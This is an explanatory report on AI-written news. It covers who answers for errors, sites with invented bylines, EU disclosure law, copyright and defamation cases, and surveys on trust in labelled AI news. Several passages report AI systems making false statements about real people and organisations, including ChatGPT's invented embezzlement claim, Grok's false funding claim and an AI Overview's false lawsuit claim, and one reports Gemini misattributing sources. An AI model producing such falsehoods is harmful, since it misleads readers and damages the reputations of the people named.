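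The question shouldn't contain the claim, because assistants often accept false premises, as they did in Suzgun and colleagues' test. A reader can also ask separately whether anybody has corrected the figure, which in this case should lead to Axios's October article. When the passage is behind a paywall, the assistant's description of it is only another secondhand account.

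## Who answers for an automated article that is wrong?

Whoever publishes an automated article is responsible for its mistakes, as with any other article. But the publisher may be a named editor who answers email or a company in Hong Kong that lists invented reporters on its site, and a complaint is only worth making if it reaches someone who can change the text.

### Who signs the articles

RuntimeWire has the simplest arrangement, since Merket puts his name on every story and readers know whom to write to with a complaint. He told Kahn that if a story is wrong, unfair or badly sourced, "it is my problem to fix". He considers it editorial work to build the system, set its standards and decide what it may publish by itself. But the site has published nearly 2,000 articles since May, according to Forward Future, so Merket may not read some stories until somebody complains about them.

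At Redazione Zero, readers can challenge an article and get a reply within 48 hours, according to Abu-Fadel. Salmeri himself decides whether to correct or withdraw it. "The system writes, but it does not rule on its own conduct," he said. This is sensible, because the site's AI verifiers have already approved the disputed article and might repeat any mistake they made. Two days is quick for a one-person site, though many readers will have moved on to other news by then. The site has published four corrections.

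We-News, another Italian site, gives its AI agents names, photographs and specialisms. "Marco Ferretti" covers sport and "Luca Moretti" covers local news. A story under the Moretti byline about Corsico, an inland town near Milan, had an artificial picture of a sea view. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that readers learn the bylines are artificial only at the foot of the articles. The site lists a company linked to Hong Kong and an editor-in-chief whose journalistic role is unclear. Italy's Order of Journalists, the profession's official body, has complained to the communications regulator and the Ministry of Justice that the site isn't registered with a court and has no editor who belongs to the Order. It asked both to consider seizing the site.

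The *South Florida Standard* didn't disclose that it had invented staff. WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026), a republished investigation by The Florida Trib, reports that its editor-in-chief, "Sofia Delgado", described as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah, did not exist. Much of the *Standard*'s content appears to come from stories on another site, Florida Politics. Drew Chapin, who runs an online reputation firm, acknowledged responsibility and called the site an experiment, one of 17 he had set up.

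At least nine "reporters" on three of these sites shared names with people accused or convicted of fraud. The *Standard*'s administrators called any such match a coincidence. The bylines may instead have been meant to push old news about those people down the search results, which is the kind of work Chapin's firm does. He would not discuss individual clients.

A real journalist's byline can also mislead readers. Poynter found the byline of Isabella Rolz, Nota's editorial director and a journalist whose career readers could look up, on 41 of the stories that copied local journalists' work. She declined to comment.

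### What a reader can check in a minute

| Sign of accountability | Quick check | How a site can fake it |
|---|---|---|
| A named person takes responsibility | Search for the name outside the site | Invent a person, or use a real journalist's name without permission |
| A named publisher with an address | Search for the company and the address | Rent a desk or register a company abroad |
| Dated corrections | Open one of the corrected articles | Generate small corrections to articles that nobody disputed |
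| A statement about AI use | Look near the byline and at the foot | Claim a human review that never happens |
| A way to complain | Look for a named contact and a deadline | Have software write the replies |

All of this is easy to fake. Chapin showed a reporter how an AI assistant could use a brief prompt and a $10 domain name to build a local news site in 15 minutes, with a mission statement, masthead, biographies, email addresses and articles. A commenter on Johnston's investigation of Acutus suggested that people could have protected themselves by looking for its masthead. That check would have worked on Acutus, which had none, but it would have made the *South Florida Standard* look respectable.

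Missing signs are therefore more informative than present ones. If a site gives no names, address or corrections, readers have nobody to complain to, whoever wrote its articles. The most useful sign is a person with a history elsewhere who publicly accepts responsibility for the articles. Almost the only traces of the *Standard*'s reporters outside the site were social media accounts from early 2026 with no posts or followers.

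A reader with more than a minute can write to the site about a specific error. If the site corrects the article, that is good evidence that somebody is in charge. A polite reply is weaker evidence because it could come from software like Acutus's "Michael Chen".

### Why corrections seldom reach the copies

In March 2009, after the film composer Maurice Jarre died, a Dublin student named Shane Fitzgerald added an invented quotation to Jarre's Wikipedia entry. Wikipedia's editors soon removed it because it had no source, but journalists had already copied it into obituaries, including one in *The Guardian*. Fitzgerald waited about a month and then told the newspapers what he had done. *The Guardian* published a correction, and others quietly changed their text. The Associated Press reported in May that a few obituaries still carried the quotation weeks after his message.

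The original was wrong only briefly, and the hoaxer had personally warned the editors of the copies. Few editors of derivative articles get even that much help. A newspaper that licenses AP's reports also receives AP's corrections, but a site that rewrites them without permission does not. The reporter who corrects a story usually doesn't know who has rewritten it.

Automated systems can make the problem worse because they are designed to find new stories. RuntimeWire's system, as Merket described it, removes duplicates and drops anything older than about 48 hours. If a newspaper corrects a four-day-old article at the same web address, such a system would probably ignore the change, both as a duplicate and as too old. Nota's sites, by contrast, presented old news as new. In March 2026 one of them reported that Utah's legislature had passed a bill on unlicensed day care, based on a television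 station's story dated 29 February 2024. The bill was already law, and the lawmaker in the story had left the legislature.

Software could check sources for later changes better than people can. A site could store the address of every source, reopen each page daily for a month and alert the editor when the text changes. At 21 articles a day, the program would recheck the sources of about 630 articles each day, a small task for one that already looks for pages to visit every 30 seconds. For now, a reader who finds a claim in a derivative article should look for corrections on the original.

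### Three separate legal questions

The law treats undisclosed AI writing, copying and false statements as different wrongs. Suppose four sites publish AI-written versions of the invented *Northmoor Echo*'s article about the cracked dam. No human reviews them, and people in the EU read them.

| Version | Disclosure | Copying | Falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three short sentences crediting the *Echo*, with an AI label | Passes | Passes | Passes |
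| The same sentences without a label | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The whole article, reworded sentence by sentence, with a label | Passes | Probably fails | Passes |
| A short draft inventing that managers "failed to act", with a label | Passes | Probably passes | Fails |

The last column assumes that the *Echo*'s own reporting is right.

### Disclosure

Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or alter text must disclose that the text is artificial if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* confirm that the rule has applied since 2 August 2026. It also covers publishers outside the EU if people in the EU use the output.

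The Commission defines "published" and "public interest" so broadly that most news would qualify. Its full guidelines, issued on 20 July (European Commission, 2026), treat text as published if a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated readers can get it, even behind a paywall. In the draft, "public interest" included politics, health, the environment, consumer protection and economic developments relevant to society, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

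A publisher is exempt from labelling if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or company also holds editorial responsibility for it. Merket and Salmeri accept responsibility, but that alone would not exempt them, and Salmeri sees no article before publication while Merket doesn't see all of his. Salmeri's charter probably would not count as editorial control, because the text itself must have gone through the process and the draft guidelines read the exception narrowly. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives market commentary without "substantive human editorial review" as an example of text that needs a label.

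How much review counts as substantive is harder to say. Johnston found that Acutus's operators typically published an article 10 seconds after resolving the last problem the software had flagged, which isn't long enough to read most articles. At the *Sacramento Bee*, reporters did review an AI rewrite but missed a serious error. Their version would probably need no label under the EU rule, because the exception depends on who checked the text, not on whether they caught its mistakes.

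A voluntary Code of Practice gives publishers a way to show that they comply. The Commission published the final version in June, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*. The code includes an optional EU icon in three variants. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that signatories promise to have a policy for human review before publication, and that established media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures. This spares newspapers some paperwork, but it also means that readers can't take a missing icon as evidence that no AI was involved.

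The Act requires disclosure by the time a reader first encounters the text, so a notice at the foot of an article, like We-News's, probably comes too late. National authorities enforce the rule, and anyone can complain to them. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or the lower of the two for small businesses. An AI content farm with a turnover of €50,000 a year therefore risks a fine of at most €1,500, and only if an authority can find its owner.

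American rules are patchier. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 and later delayed until 2 August 2026, covers AI-generated images, video and audio but not text. As introduced in February 2026, New York's FAIR News Act required newsrooms to label news substantially created by generative AI and to have a human review it before publication. Unlike in the EU, that review would not have exempted publishers from labelling.

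Nota's sites carried a vague notice, "Powered by Nota News and Springwire.ai", that didn't explain how the sites used AI. Even a clear label would not have credited the 53 journalists whose work they used.

### Copying

Copyright protects the way a journalist tells a story, but not the facts in it. The US Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a case about telephone listings, that effort alone doesn't earn copyright. The *Echo* may have spent months obtaining the dam emails, but anyone is free to report that the company knew about the crack for nine months. The rule allows people to discuss the news, but it also allows a site with no reporters to profit from somebody else's work.

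A summary can infringe copyright if it follows the original too closely. Comline sold English abstracts of a Japanese newspaper's articles. In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), a federal appeals court found that most of the disputed abstracts infringed because they reproduced the reporters' selection and arrangement of facts, along with much of the articles' wording in translation.

Courts are now applying these principles to AI summaries. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein rejected a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a nonprofit newsroom, over ChatGPT's short bullet-point summaries of its articles. He found that they differed too much from the articles in style, tone, length and sentence structure.

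Judge Colleen McMahon, of the same New York court, reached a different result in *Advance Local Media v. Cohere* that November. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, *The Atlantic* and *The Guardian*, sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, arguing that its system copied articles word for word and produced summaries detailed enough to replace them. Cohere replied that the summaries conveyed only facts, which nobody owns. McMahon refused to dismiss the claim, because some examples mixed copied phrases with close paraphrase and went well beyond reciting facts. She did not decide whether Cohere had infringed, or whether fair use, the American exception for some unlicensed copying, would protect it.

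The two decisions are compatible. A few factual bullet points are fairly safe, while a long paraphrase that keeps the reporter's order, emphasis and phrases is risky. Nota's "lightly rewritten" articles kept the originals' structure, so they look closer to the risky kind.

Publishers suing Perplexity make similar arguments. Dow Jones and the *New York Post* sued in October 2024, and *The New York Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* followed in December 2025. They object both to Perplexity copying their articles into its system and to answers that remove the need to visit their sites. Perplexity responded to the first suit by accusing the publishers of wanting corporations to own publicly reported facts. That is a good answer to a complaint about a short factual summary, but a weaker one to a complaint about reproduced passages or the copies Perplexity made to write its answers. In August 2025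 a judge refused to dismiss or move the Dow Jones case, but did not decide whether the summaries were lawful.

Publishers have occasionally won protection for facts themselves. In 1918 the Supreme Court stopped a rival agency from taking AP's fresh war news and selling it to its own newspapers. Later courts severely narrowed this "hot news" doctrine, and in 2011 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a website that reported banks' stock recommendations. The doctrine is unlikely to help most newspapers, but a case against a site that systematically sold a competitor's scoops within minutes could plausibly test it. EU law gives press publishers a separate two-year right over online use of their articles, but that right doesn't cover facts, links or very short extracts.

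Chris Mammen, an intellectual property lawyer, told Poynter that whether copying text infringes copyright depends on how much somebody takes and how they use it, but that copying photographs is much more clear-cut. Poynter found more than 30 copied images on Nota's sites. Nota's chief executive pointed out that the articles had only a few views each, but Mammen said audience size doesn't affect whether copyright applies.

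A disclosure label does not excuse copying. Under the Commission's guidelines, publishers who benefit from the lighter rules for labelling artistic or satirical deepfakes must still respect intellectual property law, and a footnote applies the same rule to news text.

### Falsehood

Under American and English law, a publisher that accurately repeats someone else's defamatory statement is generally as responsible for it as if it had made the statement itself. Adding "the *Echo* reports" helps readers trace the claim but may not protect the site that repeats it.

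Many American states make an exception for publishers who reprint a reputable news agency's report with no reason to doubt it. An automated site that published AP's text unchanged might qualify. The exception probably wouldn't cover an error the site introduced while rewriting the text, or a report it took from an unknown content farm.

American plaintiffs must also prove fault, and automation complicates this. A private person usually has to show negligence, which should often be possible because letting software publish accusations about named people without review looks careless. A politician or celebrity has to show that the publisher knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. An operator who never read the article can truthfully claim to have had no doubts, and courts have held that failing to investigate isn't enough by itself to meet this standard.

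Deliberately avoiding the truth can be enough, though. Editing logs like the ones Acutus exposed might help a plaintiff show this. They would be useful evidence if the software had flagged the false sentence before publication, but much less useful if it had flagged only punctuation errors.

It is less clear when the company that made the AI system is liable. In 2023 Fred Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint from a link. ChatGPT falsely told him that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. Riehl checked and never published the claim. Walters sued OpenAI, and a Georgia judge ruled against him in May 2025. She reasoned that, given ChatGPT's warnings and what Riehl knew, a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken the answer as fact. She also found that OpenAI was not at fault and that Walters was not harmed.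 Her reasoning about readers would do little to protect a news site, which presents its articles as fact.

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in 2025 over an AI Overview that falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says it lost customers as a result. In September 2025 a Hamburg court temporarily barred Elon Musk's company xAI from spreading a false claim that its chatbot, Grok, had made about the funding of the campaign group Campact. By the end of 2025, no American jury had decided a defamation case about an AI system's output.

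Google and other American companies may also try to rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. An app that displays another publisher's article unchanged can usually rely on it. The law applies less clearly to an AI summary, because the company's own system generated the words. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said that they didn't intend it to protect such text, but courts have barely addressed the question.

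Someone harmed by an article on an anonymous site may sue whoever distributed it. BNN Breaking, a Hong Kong site that used AI to rewrite news, put a photograph of the Irish broadcaster Dave Fanning on a story about another broadcaster's criminal trial. Microsoft's MSN portal then showed the story to a much larger audience, and Fanning sued both companies.

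## What does automated writing do to trust in news?

Trust in news fell in 2026, and few people say they are comfortable with news written by AI. There is little evidence that AI caused the fall. The clearest finding is that labelling an article as AI-written makes people trust it less, whether or not it is accurate.

### What people say

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) summarises a survey of 97,520 people in 48 markets, about 2,000 in each. In 2026, 10% used an AI chatbot for news each week, up from 7% in 2025. Over the same period, the share who trust most news most of the time fell from 40% to 37%, the lowest since the question was first asked in 2015.

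AI probably wasn't the main reason trust fell. In the United States trust fell by five points, to 25%, even though chatbot use for news didn't grow there. The researchers give more weight to political turmoil and to the drift towards social media, where people trust the news less. Trust in the most widely used outlets held up better than trust in news overall. AI may still have contributed, since 62% now worry about telling real news from fake online, four points more than in 2025. The researchers also list "AI slop" among the worries that grew in Western Europe.

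Only 20% of people trust news from chatbots, and in Britain only 6% do. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the same study, 44% of chatbot users trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who already trust them may be more likely to use them.

A separate survey, *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2026), asked about comfort with AI-written news. It covered about 2,000 people in each of nine countries in August and September: Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, Britain and the United States. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) covered all of these except Australia, Finland and Norway.

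| How the news is made | Comfortable in 2025 (six countries) | Comfortable in 2026 (nine countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely by AI | 12% | 12% |
| Mostly by AI, with some human oversight | 21% | 19% |
| Entirely by people | 62% | 67% |

The researchers don't treat a two-point gap as meaningful, so comfort with AI-made news hasn't changed. The three extra countries may account for some of the rise in the last row. In 2025, 43% of respondents were comfortable with news that a person produced with some help from AI, so many people seem to object less to the software itself than to its use without a person in charge. Simon and colleagues used ChatGPT and Claude to help analyse their data and draft their report, then reviewed the results.

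Comfort also varies widely between countries. ThePrint's *Indians biggest consumers of AI-generated news & most comfortable with it* reports that 44% of respondents in India were comfortable with AI-generated news in 2025, compared with 11% in Britain and 10% in Finland. The Indian sample is mostly English-speaking internet users, who are unlikely to be typical of the country.

Meanwhile, weekly use of AI for news in the six countries rose from 3% in 2024 to 6% in 2025 and 9% in 2026. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 72% of the people who use AI for news trust the answers. This doesn't have to conflict with the low comfort figures, because nearly all of the 9% could be among the 12% who are comfortable with it. But many other people see AI summaries without looking for them. In the nine countries, 57% had seen an AI answer in a search engine or similar service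 in the previous week.

*AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* is an AI-drafted article about the survey that Abu-Fadel (2026) edited for The Media Copilot. It says that "the supplied source" doesn't address whether labels affect comfort. That phrase makes sense in a chatbot's reply to an editor, but not in a published article. The remark is also unhelpful, because several experiments have tested what labels do.

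### What a label does to belief

Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants true and false news headlines, some written by people and some by AI, and varied whether a headline carried the label "AI-generated". The label made people rate a headline as less accurate and made them less willing to share it, whether it was true or false and whether a person or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline "false".

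Altay and Gilardi also found the likely reason. Participants assumed that "AI-generated" meant a machine had written the headline with no human supervision. That is true of articles from Redazione Zero, but at *Journal Métro* the editor checks every draft, so the label would mislead some of its readers.

Toff and Simon (2023) showed almost 1,500 Americans whole, real news articles generated by AI, with or without a label saying so. People who saw the label trusted the publisher about half a point less on an 11-point scale, but they didn't judge the articles to be less accurate or less fair. The drop was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about how journalism works, who are probably the readers a serious newspaper most wants to keep.

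Some of the articles also listed the sources used to generate them, and this largely cancelled the loss of trust. Publishers therefore have a reason to include such lists, which also help readers trace claims. But the experiment didn't test whether the trust was deserved. A content farm could add an impressive list of sources that don't support its article, much as Gemini presented its points as CBC's and then linked to other sites.

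The British experiment in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) has the best sample, with nearly 3,900 adults recruited through random sampling rather than from an online panel of volunteers. Everyone read the same article about a proposed government policy, and half saw a label saying it was AI-generated. The label made the article seem less accurate and readers less interested in the policy, but it didn't change their support for it.

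More detailed disclosure of AI use doesn't necessarily increase trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) showed 40 people political and lifestyle articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed disclosure. People checked the sources more often with either disclosure than with none, and most often with the detailed one.

Prajod's study had 40 participants, so it could easily have missed a small loss of trust from the one-line note. It also added different information from Toff and Simon's experiment, which may explain why the results seem to clash. A detailed account of what the AI did gives readers more reasons to worry, but they can check a list of sources. The increase in source-checking is the most encouraging finding in any of these experiments, because few people otherwise open a source.

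### Why publishers may prefer to keep quiet

An overwhelming majority of readers want publishers to tell them when AI has shaped an article, according to Editor & Publisher's *Most readers want publishers to label AI-generated articles*, which describes Toff and Simon's work. However, a publisher that labels such an article loses some of their trust, even if the article is accurate.

A publisher that doesn't label its AI text may even gain trust. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) describes a test of labels on pictures with more than 1,300 people in the United States and the European Union. Labels on AI-generated images made both false and true claims less believable. Once participants were used to seeing labels, they also found false claims more credible when those claims came with an unlabelled, human-made picture. If news articles work the same way, each outlet that labels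 its AI text makes the unlabelled text on other sites look a little more trustworthy.

The best evidence for disclosing AI use comes from 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported in 2025. People trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, but trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use than when the person disclosed it. The examples came from settings such as teaching, office work and investment, so the size of the effect in news is unknown.

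Not disclosing AI use also doesn't protect a publisher from suspicion. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, and varied whether the photograph had a credit and the image a label. On average, the choice of picture had little effect on how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter. But people who thought the picture was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, and rated the outlet lower by about as much, even when the photograph was real. Labels modestly reduced these gaps. The researchers couldn't assign beliefs at random, so some of the 10-point gap may reflect other differences between people who suspect a photograph is fake and people who don't.

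In Toff and Simon's experiment, a label lowered trust by half a point. If being exposed for unlabelled automated writing lowers trust by two points, which is a guess, a publisher concerned only with its own reputation does better to omit the label unless the chance of exposure is higher than one in four. Most newspapers appear to have taken that risk, knowingly or not, since Russell and colleagues found so few disclosures. Detectors raise the chance of exposure, and the EU's disclosure rule adds a possible fine.

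Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes a more realistic test, in which newsrooms put disclosures on their own published stories and surveyed readers. The results were mixed, even though a journalist had reviewed every story and most of the disclosures mentioned the review. People who answer a survey at the foot of an article are likely to have stronger views about AI than those who don't.

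### Do warnings make people doubt true news?

General warnings about misinformation do seem to reduce belief in true news as well as false news. In 2020 Katherine Clayton and colleagues reported this effect on Americans' belief in headlines after a general warning about misleading articles on social media. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues ran three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, and found that fact-checks, tips on spotting misinformation and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in both true and false claims.

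A label on a single article seems to do less harm than a sweeping statement about AI content farms. In the British experiment, people who saw a label didn't become more worried about misinformation in general. But telling people that most local news sites are fake, as O'Connor did, may put them off a real local paper, which is more likely to be right than whatever they read instead.

### Does rewriting starve reporting?

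Economists would call reporting a public good: once someone has published a fact, others can use it without paying. The argument that automation will ruin journalism applies this idea in four steps:

1. Rewriting an article costs far less than reporting it.
2. Readers, and the advertisers who follow them, move from the original to the copy.
3. The newsroom that did the reporting loses income.
4. It reports less, so there is less for anyone to summarise.

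Sites that publish rewritten articles compete with news organisations, as do search engines and chatbots that answer readers directly. The Reuters Institute's *Your AI butler will serve you “factslop”* criticises the second group, arguing that AI answers feel like abundance but will starve many of the institutions that establish facts.

RuntimeWire's rewritten articles cost a little under $5 each, and a single phone call by a paid reporter can cost more.

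There is little evidence that rewriting sites take many readers from the originals. Merket and Nota have acknowledged publishing articles that almost nobody read. Brown Brothers Media is the main exception, because its titles appeared prominently in Google News. A reader who opened one of its articles there may well have otherwise opened the original. But Reach, a British newspaper group, blamed other rivals for a 46% fall in its traffic from Google Discover, a personalised feed for phones, in the second half of the year. Its chief executive told investors that Google was favouring video and posts by ordinary users, according to the Reuters Institute.

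Brown Brothers' abrupt stop in September 2026 was a good opportunity to measure whether its sites had been taking readers from the outlets they rewrote. If they had, those outlets' traffic on the same subjects should have risen in October. Nobody seems to have published that comparison.

Google search traffic to publishers fell by 33% worldwide between November 2024 and November 2025, and by 38% in the United States, according to data on more than 2,500 sites from the analytics company Chartbeat, quoted by the Reuters Institute. AI answers probably explain a good part of this, since randomised evidence shows that AI Overviews reduce clicks. They can't explain all of it, because Google mostly keeps Overviews off searches for breaking news, and the fall also includes people who have moved from searching to watching video. Publishers expect search traffic to fall another 43% over the next three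 years, but the recent fall may have made them too pessimistic.

Among people who use AI chatbots for news, 42% told the Reuters Institute that they always or often click through to the source. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's browsing data, which showed a click on a source in an Overview in 1% of visits. Chatbot users and Google users are different groups, but some of the 42% are probably describing what they think they ought to do.

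**Income.** How much a newsroom loses depends on where its money comes from. Here are two invented examples, in which search traffic falls by a third and advertising income falls in step with visits:

| | Paper with subscribers | Free site |
|---|---|---|
| Share of visits from search | 30% | 60% |
| Visits lost | 10% | 20% |
| Share of income from advertising | 40% | 90% |
| Income lost | 4% | 18% |

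The free site loses more than four times as large a share of its income. Real figures will vary widely, but free outlets are likely to be hit harder, and people who can't afford a subscription rely on them.

Subscriptions have held roughly steady but have not filled the gap. In the 20 richer countries that the Reuters Institute tracks, 17% of people paid for online news in 2026, down from 18% in 2025. Some publishers are still growing. The Mill Media, a British company that publishes local reporting in six cities, has about 13,000 paying subscribers.

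Licensing, in which AI companies pay to use articles, helps a few large publishers. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July 2025 that Amazon would pay *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, roughly 1% of the newspaper company's revenue. Most publishers get far less. *Media, democracy and generative AI*, a research review by Colom, Murray and Poblet, concludes that AI companies collect journalism on a huge scale and give publishers negligible traffic or payment in return. The companies' programs also visit news sites so often that they strain servers, which small outlets find hardest to afford.

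The last step, in which there is less news to summarise, is the least certain. Northwestern University's Medill journalism school counted 136 American newspaper closures in the year to autumn 2025, against about 130 the year before. Newspapers were closing at a similar rate well before chatbots, so AI hasn't visibly sped up closures. It may still do so, because a newspaper can cut reporters for years before it closes, and those cuts don't show up in a count of closures.

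Some summaries also don't need a newsroom. *Claude's ability to remix 'liquid content' is 'serious challenge for news media'* (Tobitt, 2026) reports a talk by the media researcher Nic Newman, who had asked Claude about heatwaves in Britain. It produced answers, graphs he could filter by region, and the official weather warnings. Much of that information comes from weather services. An AI system can go on summarising temperature records after the last local paper closes, but it can't replace the former employee who gave emails about the dam to the invented *Northmoor Echo*.

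Copying didn't destroy reporting in the past, partly because readers rewarded originality. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud found that French outlets that published more original news in 2013 attracted more readers, which offset some of the damage from copying. This reward depends on readers knowing who had the story first. An AI answer that blends five sources into one paragraph weakens it, even if the answer links to all five.

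The Reuters Institute's *The information ecosystem is being redrawn by AI* is more hopeful about the same traffic figures. It expects money to concentrate in premium brands that deal directly with their audiences and in cheap services at enormous scale. That would benefit *The New York Times* as a premium brand. A regional paper that covers courts and councils for a general audience fits neither description, though The Mill's subscriber base suggests that a local outlet can be a premium brand too.

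So far, the evidence for the argument is strongest where AI answers take search traffic from free, advertising-funded sites. For rewriting sites, the evidence shows that copying is cheap and sometimes dishonest, but not that it has cost newsrooms much.

### What automated news offers readers

Medill counted 213 American counties with no local news outlet. Residents there would usually have no account of a council meeting without an automated one. Moj Kraj and Tucson Daily Brief already provide automated local coverage. When the source is a public recording that no journalist was going to watch, an automated account doesn't take readers away from anyone's reporting.

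Translation and simpler language help some readers. The Reuters Institute found that 33% of people who use chatbots for news do so partly to read it in their preferred language, and 30% do so to make news easier to understand. In 2025, 48% of 18- to 24-year-olds who used AI for news had asked it to make a story easier to understand, compared with 27% of those aged 55 and over. Many news organisations still don't offer plainer writing, though they could have done so years ago.

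If 17% of people pay for online news, the other 83% can read only free news, so a short, accurate summary that credits a paywalled investigation is more useful to them than a headline. In *AI's got news for you*, a report for the British think tank IPPR, Powell and Jung (2026) also worry about whether news organisations will survive, but argue that society is missing opportunities for AI to improve the news.

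These benefits don't reach everyone who could use them. Among the keenest followers of the news, 18% use chatbots for news each week, compared with 7% of people who check the news once a day. Simon and colleagues found that 18% of people have paid access to an AI system, the same share as have paid access to news. AI summaries may be most useful to people who already had plenty to read.

Few researchers have tested whether automated news leaves people better informed. The closest evidence is about chatbots. In experiments with 2,858 people in Britain, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compared discussing political issues with an AI system to searching the web about them. Both increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, by about the same amount. These results may not apply to people who glance at a summary on a phone, because the participants had set out to learn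 about a topic and could ask questions.

Accuracy tests like Xia and colleagues' establish that a summary usually matches its article, which is necessary, but they don't measure what readers remember or do. For local news, a direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could take similar counties without a newspaper, start an automated news service in half of them, and ask residents a year later what the council had decided, whether the decisions affected them, and how they could object. They could also ask residents which of the service's stories had been wrong.
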